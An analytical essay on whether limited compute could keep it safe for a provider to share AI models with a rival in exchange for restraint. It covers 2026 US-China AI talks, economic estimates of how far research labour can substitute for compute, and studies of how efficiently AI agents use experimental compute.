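# Can Limited Compute Keep Shared AI Models Safe in Agreements That Trade Access for Restraint?

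## The bargain and the argument that scarce compute makes it safe

In an access-for-restraint bargain, one party (the provider) shares its AI models and another (the recipient) accepts limits on its own AI development in exchange. Either could be a state or a laboratory, though most proposals have the United States as provider and an ally or China as recipient. No state has announced such a bargain. The idea is part of a wider discussion about how countries without the most advanced AI might share in its benefits and what the leading countries could ask for in return.

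The shared models could help the recipient build the systems it has promised not to build. AI models can now write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so a state that gains a better model also gains better research help. One reply is that AI research also needs specialised chips, so a recipient with few of them cannot do much with extra research help, however good it is. If that is right, a provider could share even its best models with a rival at little risk, as long as the rival stays short of chips.

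Compute is the computing work that such chips can do. The term can refer to a stock of chips or to the number of operations they perform over some period. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its performance relative to one H100, a data-centre chip made by the US company Nvidia.

### Proposals to trade access for restraint

Most proposals for sharing AI across borders do not trade access for restraint. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They find three motives for it: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the leading states. They also distinguish between sharing resources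 such as chips and data, sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing money. An access-for-restraint bargain combines the geopolitical motive with access to systems. Dennis and colleagues note that leading states could make access depend on compliance with safety protocols, but warn that wider access could also spread dangerous capabilities or intensify the competition it was meant to reduce. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, start from fairness to poorer countries but also pair access with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

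*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government could offer other states and what it might get in return, argues more directly for using access as an inducement. One use is to build a coalition whose members adopt domestic safety rules and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, with shared benefits to compensate them for the burden. This idea comes from "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe. The other use is to secure the US lead, so that American developers could slow down for safety work without a rival catching up. In that case, a competitor might receive narrow models useful mainly for defence, and in return it would stop certain high-risk development and refrain from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

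The provider can limit the access it gives in many ways. According to the essay, it could share a narrow model, or a general one that is one to three generations old. It could also filter the answers, monitor use in real time, slow the model down, cap the number of copies that run at once, or keep the power to cut off access.

Each of these controls makes the offer safer for the provider but less valuable to the recipient. The essay accepts that a state giving up its own advanced AI programme will probably want more than slow, filtered, revocable access to last year's model. It therefore distinguishes benefit sharing, which roughly preserves the balance of power, from power-sharing, which shifts it, and counts unmonitored access to the top US models as power-sharing. It suggests that China might refuse anything less, for fear that the United States would later break the agreement and leave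 China with little in return for its restraint.

If scarce chips hold the recipient back, as the hardware argument claims, then generous access to the best model remains benefit sharing, and the provider can offer enough to justify a real concession. The essay's remarks on compute are consistent with this argument, since it warns that sharing scarce computing resources with states that want to overtake the United States could undermine the US lead. It also recommends phased agreements with reversible steps, in which China might halt its frontier programme without dismantling it. The recipient would then keep its chips and researchers, so the provider has to consider what they could achieve with its models if the recipient changed its mind.

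### The official talks of 2026

Governments are nowhere near such a bargain. After US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

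Later that month the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dialogue covers risks and benefits and comes with a channel for incidents. Beijing's public position was milder. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, who also insisted that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance.

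Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent listed the aims of the AI dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing best practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. None of these aims offers model access or limits either country's AI development. According to Bessent, the Shenzhen summit produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The next round of the AI dialogue was set for the 27th, evidently of November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the website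 of Taiwan's United Daily News.

US policy has, if anything, moved towards restricting access. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, none of them Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but as of July it still reserved the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. AsiaOne reported that in November the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent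 computing power.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue that access to US models "should not even be part of the agenda" for the talks, and that export controls should stay off it too. They want technical experts to meet regularly to discuss testing and mitigation, with neither side acting only because the other does. They think trust is too low for anything more, and that negotiating over concessions would crowd out the useful technical work. Red lines and release restrictions might come later, after a period of confidence-building.

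They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for the contrary view that the talks should seek agreements likely to constrain China's AI development somewhat, along with modest constraints on US capabilities. But McGuire also wants tighter export controls and the largest possible American lead. He proposes trading restraint for restraint, without the access that an access-for-restraint bargain would offer.

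The Brookings objection is about politics and sequence. It is a good reason not to expect a bargain soon, but it doesn't address whether a provider could safely share its models if the politics changed.

### What the chips are for, and where the shared model runs

AI laboratories use compute mainly for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, such as a change to the training data or the network's design, by training one small model with the change and another without it and comparing the two. Many ideas fail, and some that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers repeat the promising tests at several sizes. A final training run then combines the ideas that worked in one large model, which can use a large number of chips for weeks or months. Inference compute runs a trained model, either to serve users or to work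 as a research agent that plans a task, writes and runs code, and acts on the results with little supervision.

Experiments, training and serving customers all draw on the same stock of chips, so a country with 100,000 chips has fewer than that available for experiments.

How the provider shares its model therefore matters. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's machines and the recipient sends it requests over a network, which leaves the recipient's own chips free for experiments. The provider can monitor, slow down or end this access. If the provider transfers the weights instead, the recipient runs the model on its own chips, and every running copy leaves fewer of them for experiments. But the provider then loses all of that control, and the recipient can copy and retrain the model as it likes.

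### Uplift

The right measure of how much the shared model helps is uplift, which is the recipient's AI research progress with that model minus its progress with the best model it could otherwise use. Suppose that in a year a laboratory would make twelve months of progress without any AI help, eighteen with the best model it can build or download for itself, and twenty-one with the provider's model. The uplift is three months. A comparison with no AI at all would give nine, which exaggerates the effect because the laboratory would have gained six of those months anyway.

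Under this definition, a provider that shares an old model may give no uplift if the recipient already has one as good. Uplift can also grow during an agreement, so an estimate made at signing covers only the first year. A recipient that keeps its promise stops improving its own models. If the agreement entitles it to the provider's newest models, the gap between those and what it could otherwise use will widen each year, unless freely available models from elsewhere keep pace.

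### The argument in four premises

The claim that scarce compute makes sharing safe can be set out like this:

Premise 1: AI research needs compute, and the recipient has to supply its own.

Premise 2: More or better AI labour cannot replace that compute.

Premise 3: A given stock of chips yields a stable amount of research.

Premise 4: The stock is limited, and the provider knows its size for the life of the agreement.

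The argument's conclusion is that the shared models cannot speed up the recipient's AI research by much, and that the provider can estimate at signing how far that research will get.

To see how the conclusion follows, take an illustrative case: a recipient with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a provider with 1,000,000, and an agreement that lasts three years. Write *C* for the recipient's chips, *T* for the length of the agreement in years, and *r* for the amount of research that one chip can support in a year. Research cannot proceed without the recipient's own chips (premise 1), extra labour cannot stand in for them (premise 2), and *r* stays put (premise 3). The recipient's progress over the agreement then has a ceiling:

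progress ≤ *r* × *C* × *T*

In the example, *C* × *T* is 300,000 chip-years. Under premise 4, the provider has a reliable figure for *C*, so it can calculate the ceiling before it signs. The argument is attractive entirely because the shared model does not appear in the formula.

However, a ceiling on progress implies little uplift only if the recipient is already close to that ceiling. If the recipient lacks good researchers, its chips may sit idle for part of the week or run badly designed experiments. A shared model could then speed up its progress a good deal without violating any of the four premises. The argument therefore needs a further assumption that compute, rather than talent, initially limits the recipient's progress.

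The premises can also fail, and they fail in different ways.

The first could fail in two ways. The recipient might not need its own compute if the hosted agents can run experiments on the provider's machines. It might also train its own models on the shared model's answers (distillation), and so benefit from compute the provider has already used. In either case, *C* would no longer limit what the recipient can do.

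Premise 2 fails if labour can replace compute. A large enough supply of AI researchers could then make progress with few experiments, for instance by working out on paper which ideas will fail. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

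Premise 3 fails if *r* rises, which could happen in two ways. First, better agents may choose and run their experiments with less waste. The compute multiplier measures how many times less experimental compute one researcher or agent needs than another to reach the same result. Second, training methods may improve. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that efficiency. If efficiency tripled during the agreement, the recipient's 100,000 chips would do the training work that 300,000 would have done at signing. The record of Chinese laboratories, which have worked under chip controls for years, is an obvious test of this premise.

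Premise 4 fails if the recipient has more chips than the provider thinks, or acquires more later. Before the November rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting overseas data centres and another 7% through smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If that forecast is right, a provider that counted only legally bought chips inside China would miss close to 40% of the total.

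These failures call for different remedies. If shared agents replace compute or make it go further, the sharing itself creates the danger, and a provider that hosts the model can withdraw access. Smuggled chips and published improvements in method would have reached the recipient even without the bargain, and cutting off the model does not take them back. The provider's mistake in that case was to sign an agreement based on a compute figure that did not hold.

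### Staying ahead and staying below a danger level

Whether a given failure matters depends on what the provider wanted from the agreement. The provider may have a relative aim, which is to stay ahead of the recipient. Bessent expressed this aim when he said, according to AsiaOne, that US laboratories needed to maintain their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The non-proliferation proposals instead aim to keep the recipient below some absolute level of capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, no matter how far ahead the provider is.

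The provider can keep its lead even if the recipient crosses the danger level, as the illustrative case shows. Suppose that with the methods known at signing, a model above the danger level would take 500,000 chip-years, including experiments. The recipient has only 300,000 chip-years over the three years, so it cannot build one. If new methods then halve the requirement to 250,000, it can build one after two and a half years. Provided both parties have the new methods, the provider still has ten times the recipient's effective compute, so a negotiator who cared only about the lead would see no problem.

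The provider's lead can also shrink without the recipient getting any closer to the danger level. Suppose the methods do not change, but the provider stops its own research for two of the three years to work on safety, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* hopes a secure lead would allow. The provider then spends 1,000,000 chip-years on advancing its models instead of 3,000,000, and its advantage over the whole term falls from ten to one to a little over three to one. Low uplift helps preserve the lead and keep the recipient below the danger level, but it is not enough for either, because a recipient can gain on a paused provider or reach the danger level by its own efforts alone.

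## Whether research labour can replace compute

A shared model adds labour to the recipient's research because the recipient can run far more agents than researchers it could hire. According to premises 1 and 2, this extra labour achieves little unless the recipient also has more compute of its own.

### Whether the recipient needs its own chips

In principle, research labour could replace experiments entirely. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a toy example that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt. An unlimited number of AI researchers could work out an experiment's result by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson doesn't think this is feasible in practice. AI researchers also run on chips, so this would save some experimental compute but use far more inference compute.

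AI laboratories devote most of their research compute to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, along with similar estimates for Chinese companies. Laboratories would probably not use so much compute on experiments if their researchers could work out the results on paper, so AI research almost certainly needs compute.

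The recipient has to supply that compute itself unless hosted agents can run experiments on the provider's machines. The provider can forbid this, but it then has to monitor how the agents use the computing power they have. This part of premise 1 therefore holds only if the provider enforces the ban.

### A formula for research effort

Premise 2 is harder to test, because the answer is a matter of degree. Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, and most of the debate about AI research uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

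F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *F* is research effort, the amount of effective research a laboratory does in a given period. *K* is the laboratory's experimental compute, and *L* is its research labour, which includes both people and AI agents. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the starting point, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the simpler Cobb–Douglas formula, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

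Suppose γ is 0.5 and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so its research effort is also 1. The table shows its research effort if it adds labour but no compute.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | about 5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

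Research effort has a ceiling only when σ is below 1. The exponent on *L* is then negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort approaches γ^(σ/(σ−1)) × K. This is the mathematical form of the claim that scarce compute limits research. But the ceiling may be well above the starting level. Even at σ = 0.5, which is strong complementarity, enough labour doubles the laboratory's research effort with no new chips. A provider therefore cannot assume that a shared model will have little effect just because compute and labour are complements.

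Doubling labour gives almost the same result in every row. At the starting point, 1% more labour adds about 0.5% more effort whatever σ is, and σ only determines how quickly that return falls as labour increases. σ therefore matters most when the shared model adds a lot of labour.

Uplift depends on how much more labour the recipient has with the provider's model than with its own. Suppose the recipient's own best model already gives it ten times its original labour, and the provider's model would give it a hundred times. At σ = 0.5, its effort rises from 1.8 to 2.0, or about 9%, because it was already close to the ceiling. At σ = 0.7 the gain is about 55%, and at σ = 1 its effort more than triples. The argument that scarce chips make sharing safe is therefore strongest when the recipient already has plenty of capable AI labour and σ is well below 1.

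The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of AI laboratories' research spending, with a central figure of two thirds. If a laboratory spends efficiently, this share equals γ at the starting point. With γ at two thirds, the ceiling falls from about 5 to 2.6 at σ = 0.7, and from 2 to 1.5 at σ = 0.5. A recipient with many researchers and few chips would have an even lower ceiling relative to its starting point if σ is below 1.

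The formula can also be used to compare hosted access with receiving the weights. If hosted agents give the recipient ten times its original labour, it keeps all its chips for experiments and the table applies directly. If it receives the weights instead and uses half its chips to run the same number of agents, *K* falls to 0.5. At σ = 0.7 its effort is then 1.4 instead of 2.4, and at σ = 0.5 it is 0.95, slightly less than before it had the agents. A sensible recipient would run fewer agents, but when chips are scarce and labour cannot replace them, hosted access can still speed up its research more than the weights would, even though it gives the provider more control.

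### What laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for leading AI laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to find out which row of the table applies. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year.

Research effort cannot be observed directly, so they inferred σ from what laboratories bought. They assumed that each laboratory obtains its research effort as cheaply as it can. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, such a laboratory uses more compute per employee, and the more easily compute replaces labour, the larger the shift. The formula implies this relationship:

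ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

*H* is the number of employees, *w* their wage and *r* the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the laboratory responds by using twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If it keeps compute per employee the same, σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu fitted a line to the 27 observations, with a separate constant for each firm, and used its slope as their estimate of σ.

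The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes, and premise 2 would be badly wrong. A hundredfold increase in labour would then multiply research effort by 35.

Some of Whitfill and Wu's checks gave much lower estimates. Using only the years from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is consistent with values below 1. Calculating compute prices differently gave 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value of 0.89 would make research labour and compute complements rather than substitutes.

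In practice, though, the difference between 0.89 and 1 hardly matters. With γ at 0.5 and σ at 0.89, the ceiling is about 300 times the starting effort, and tenfold labour still multiplies effort by 2.9. For a provider, how far σ is from 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

The data are weak. Headcounts include product and operations staff as well as researchers. DeepMind's accounts gave wages for most of the period, but OpenAI's covered only its early years as a non-profit. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and had to guess which chips each firm used each year.

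The figures for research compute are the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every firm in every year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that nine times as much compute went to experiments as to final training runs. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimate of 2.58 would not change, because the error would affect only the constant in the equation. If the ratio changed over the decade, the slope could be wrong.

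Whitfill and Wu also measured how laboratories traded compute against people, because they assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025. A shared model would instead supply agents, which work faster than people and may be better at some research tasks and worse at others.

### Counting experiments instead of chips

The same paper contains a second estimate that points the other way. Frontier models have grown so much that an experiment large enough to be informative ten years ago may now be too small to reveal anything about a leading model. Perhaps what research needs, then, is experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and compute is useful only for running them. Whitfill and Wu count these near-frontier experiments as:

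E = x × K_res / K_train

*K_res* is research compute, *K_train* is the compute needed for a frontier training run, and *x* measures how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If a laboratory has enough research compute for one frontier training run, and only full-size experiments are informative, *x* is 1 and it can run one experiment. If experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative, *x* is 1,000 and it can run a thousand.

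When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with *E* in the production function, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, labour and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements, so extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises. Premise 2 would then hold in its strictest form.

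The same data on prices and headcounts can support the view that research labour can replace compute or the view that it cannot. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee, which suggests that one can substitute for the other. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories kept paying for these experiments instead of hiring more people, as one would expect if researchers need them.

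Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, though they think the data for raw compute are somewhat better. But if raw compute were what mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The assumed ratio of research to training compute is a bigger problem here than in the raw-compute version. Because the ratio is always one third, the number of near-frontier experiments, *K_res/K_train*, is the same in every observation. The authors acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. All the information about substitution comes from changes in headcount, so the estimate of −0.10 is poor evidence that labour cannot replace experiments.

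Even if the near-frontier version is right, it is less reassuring for a provider than it seems, because *E* is a ratio. In the illustrative case, the provider has ten times the recipient's chips. If both split their compute evenly between experiments and training, and learn equally well from small tests, they can run the same number of near-frontier experiments, though the recipient's experiments and models are ten times smaller. The recipient's shortage of chips limits the size of the model it can build, but not how quickly it can improve methods for models of that size. This matters if a fairly small model could cross the danger level.

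Much also depends on *x*, which Whitfill and Wu treat as a constant. An agent that could predict large-scale results from smaller tests would raise *x*, and so could run more useful experiments on the same chips. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* accordingly treats whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a key question. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to doubt that they do. Much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that have a greater effect at larger scales, and researchers with little compute could easily miss these.

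### The dispute between Epoch and Forethought

Without good data from AI research, some researchers have looked to other industries. The research organisation Epoch AI argued in a post quoted by Forethought that complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy and should be the starting assumption for AI too. It gave the example of US manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was 0.7. Epoch thought complementarity this strong was enough to halt a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms ever faster on the same hardware, before efficiency had improved tenfold.

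In the table, σ = 0.7 puts the ceiling at about five times the starting effort, though Davidson rounds slightly differently and gets six. He also reports hearing that economists' estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling for AI research between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

Davidson's essay gives several reasons not to apply these figures to AI. One is that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two in the underlying studies, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many factors of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This objection applies equally to high and low values of σ, so it makes every entry in the hundredfold column of the table less reliable.

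Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. A factory that hires extra workers cannot use them well until it changes its methods. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking agents might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, in which case the higher long-run figures would apply almost immediately. This is speculative, but a three-year agreement would give even human managers some time to adapt.

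He also objects that economists' estimates of σ describe the effect of adding workers, while a better model would also supply smarter and faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the point matters to a provider, because the reason to share the best model rather than an old one is that it does better work.

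Davidson argues mainly that the low ceilings are hard to believe. An unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every step of training. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. He bases this range on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

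Davidson applies a historical test to the near-frontier version. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it did not. That is a good reason to doubt σ = 0 with a constant *x*, because under those assumptions no number of extra researchers could have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, because research staff grew over the same period and could have made up part of the loss.

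History is also evidence against a low σ for raw compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has changed by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, and research labour by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If σ were low, such uneven growth should have made one of the inputs nearly worthless at some point. Suppose σ is 0.7 and the two inputs are equally important today. When compute was 10,000 times scarcer relative to labour, 1% more labour would have added only about 0.02% to research effort. The commenter thinks extra researchers were clearly more useful than that, even with much less compute.

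Someone pointed out in reply in the same discussion that relative prices also changed enormously, so a change in the ratio of compute to labour proves nothing unless it is compared with the change in prices. Whitfill and Wu attempted this comparison. Davidson accepted the commenter's objection as a further reason to put σ above 0.83 for raw compute, but he thought it was weaker against the near-frontier version, in which one input has hardly grown.

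The commenter also asked readers to imagine a company with OpenAI's chips but much worse staff, who think ten times more slowly and whose best member is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. If its research would be about ten times slower than OpenAI's, the commenter argued, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better labour to stop exactly at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though he didn't consider it decisive. A defender of that version could reply that better labour helps only until a laboratory is designing its experiments about as well as possible.

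These arguments make a σ as low as 0.5 unlikely for raw compute, but they don't show that σ is above 1 or how far near-frontier experiments limit research. Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the existing substitution estimates inconclusive. They propose the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

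### A single speed-up and a self-sustaining one

Most of this literature was written to answer a different question from the provider's. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more hardware, because better AI finds better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. Whitfill and Wu model the growth of algorithm quality, *A*, as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which algorithms improve, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new discoveries. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps *F*, and runaway growth requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a φ implausible, since progress would then explode even with a fixed number of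 human researchers. If σ is above 1, φ + λ > 1 is enough for runaway growth.

Ho and Whitfill find that at σ = 1, between these two cases, holding compute fixed would cut the returns to research effort by a factor of three. All their central estimates then fall below the level at which progress would keep accelerating. They stress that the estimates are very uncertain, partly because the data omit much of the work that laboratories borrow from academia and other branches of AI.

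Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI is enough to speed up further progress while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay the same. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability) > 1

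They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, so the condition holds if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

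Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with an estimate based on reports from Anthropic's engineers, who said AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineering were still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their gains, which would make the true figure lower still. But they also think the effect of each point is growing, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

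A shared model can speed up the recipient's research without any feedback, so the gap between 9% and 15% should not reassure a provider. If access doubles the recipient's pace on the first day and never increases it further, the recipient still does six years' worth of research over a three-year agreement. In the illustrative case, new methods that halved the compute needed for a dangerous model brought that model within the recipient's reach. If the recipient would have taken four years to find those methods alone, it now finds them in two, and it has enough compute to build the model half a year later, before the agreement ends.

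Hosted access may even prevent the feedback loop from forming on the recipient's side. When the recipient discovers a better algorithm, the provider's agents do not improve. To benefit from the discovery, the recipient has to train its own model, which the agreement may forbid. But if the agreement entitles the recipient to each new model from the provider, the recipient benefits whenever the provider's research speeds up.

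The same 9% gives a rough estimate of the single speed-up. If the provider's model scores ten points higher than the recipient's best alternative, 9% a point compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity. If this is equivalent to 2.4 times the research labour, with γ at 0.5 and chips unchanged, research effort rises by about 40% at σ = 0.5, 50% at σ = 0.7 and 65% at σ = 2.58. If progress rises in proportion to effort, the recipient gains between one and two extra years of research over a three-year agreement. The gain would be smaller if the productivity figure is overstated or if compute has a heavier weight. It disappears if near-frontier experiments and labour are perfect complements, unless better agents can learn as much from smaller experiments.

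## How better agents stretch a fixed compute budget

The amount of research that a given stock of chips yields depends partly on who plans the experiments, although under premise 3 it is stable. Two researchers with identical chips can make very different progress if one tests the right ideas first. The compute multiplier measures this difference. An agent with a multiplier of 2 relative to a human expert needs half as much experimental compute to reach the same result.

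When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, experimental compute limits a laboratory's research effort, and extra labour only moves the laboratory closer to that limit. A higher multiplier raises the limit by making each unit of compute go further. In the earlier table, unlimited labour could at most double research effort at σ = 0.5. With a multiplier of 2, the limit is four times the starting effort. A provider that correctly believes labour cannot replace compute could therefore still misjudge how far the recipient will get.

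### Faster work and better experiments

A good agent can write and run experiments faster, or it can choose better ones. Working faster shortens the wait between experiments, but each experiment still takes the same number of chip-hours. Choosing better experiments reduces the compute needed, because the agent reaches the same result with fewer or smaller ones. Speed still matters if the chips would otherwise sit idle while somebody writes code.

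*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chip time research agents waste, using hundreds of experiments on a simulated chip that replays recorded runs. Without help, the agents spent 52% of their chip time on work that the answer needed and 22% on work that it did not, and left the chips idle for the other 26%. Eliminating both kinds of waste would almost double the useful work from the same chips.

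Telling the agents to finish faster or to keep every chip busy did not solve the problem. A harness (the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools) removed over 80% of the extra time across five models. Pakhomov and colleagues released it as open source, so a recipient could use it without any agreement. This weakens premise 3, because the same chips can yield more research within months, but the gain does not come from the shared model.

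An agent can also save compute directly by rewriting training code so that the same experiment takes less chip time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which each new Claude model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

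Anthropic reported these figures from its own test, and a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so a laboratory that has already optimised its training code cannot expect 52 times as much research from its chips. But the recipient would keep any faster code that a shared agent wrote for it, even if the provider later ended access.

Anthropic has less evidence that its models choose experiments well. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice could have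 been better, these results don't show that the models have better judgement than its researchers. The company still considers research judgement a human strength.

### Measuring the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at choosing experiments separately from programming skill. Its eight tasks are typical of AI development and include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers in advance, but they published a similar one that they did not use. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score measures how well the model predicts other text.

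Two agents share the work on each task. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets their results but cannot run any code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment on a single H100 and writes a report. Other models monitor the exchange to stop the Researcher from dictating code and the Coder from giving research advice. Because the Coder is the same for every Researcher, differences in score should mostly reflect how well each Researcher plans and interprets experiments.

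A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. As with hosted access, the compute the Researcher uses to think does not count towards the 40 hours.

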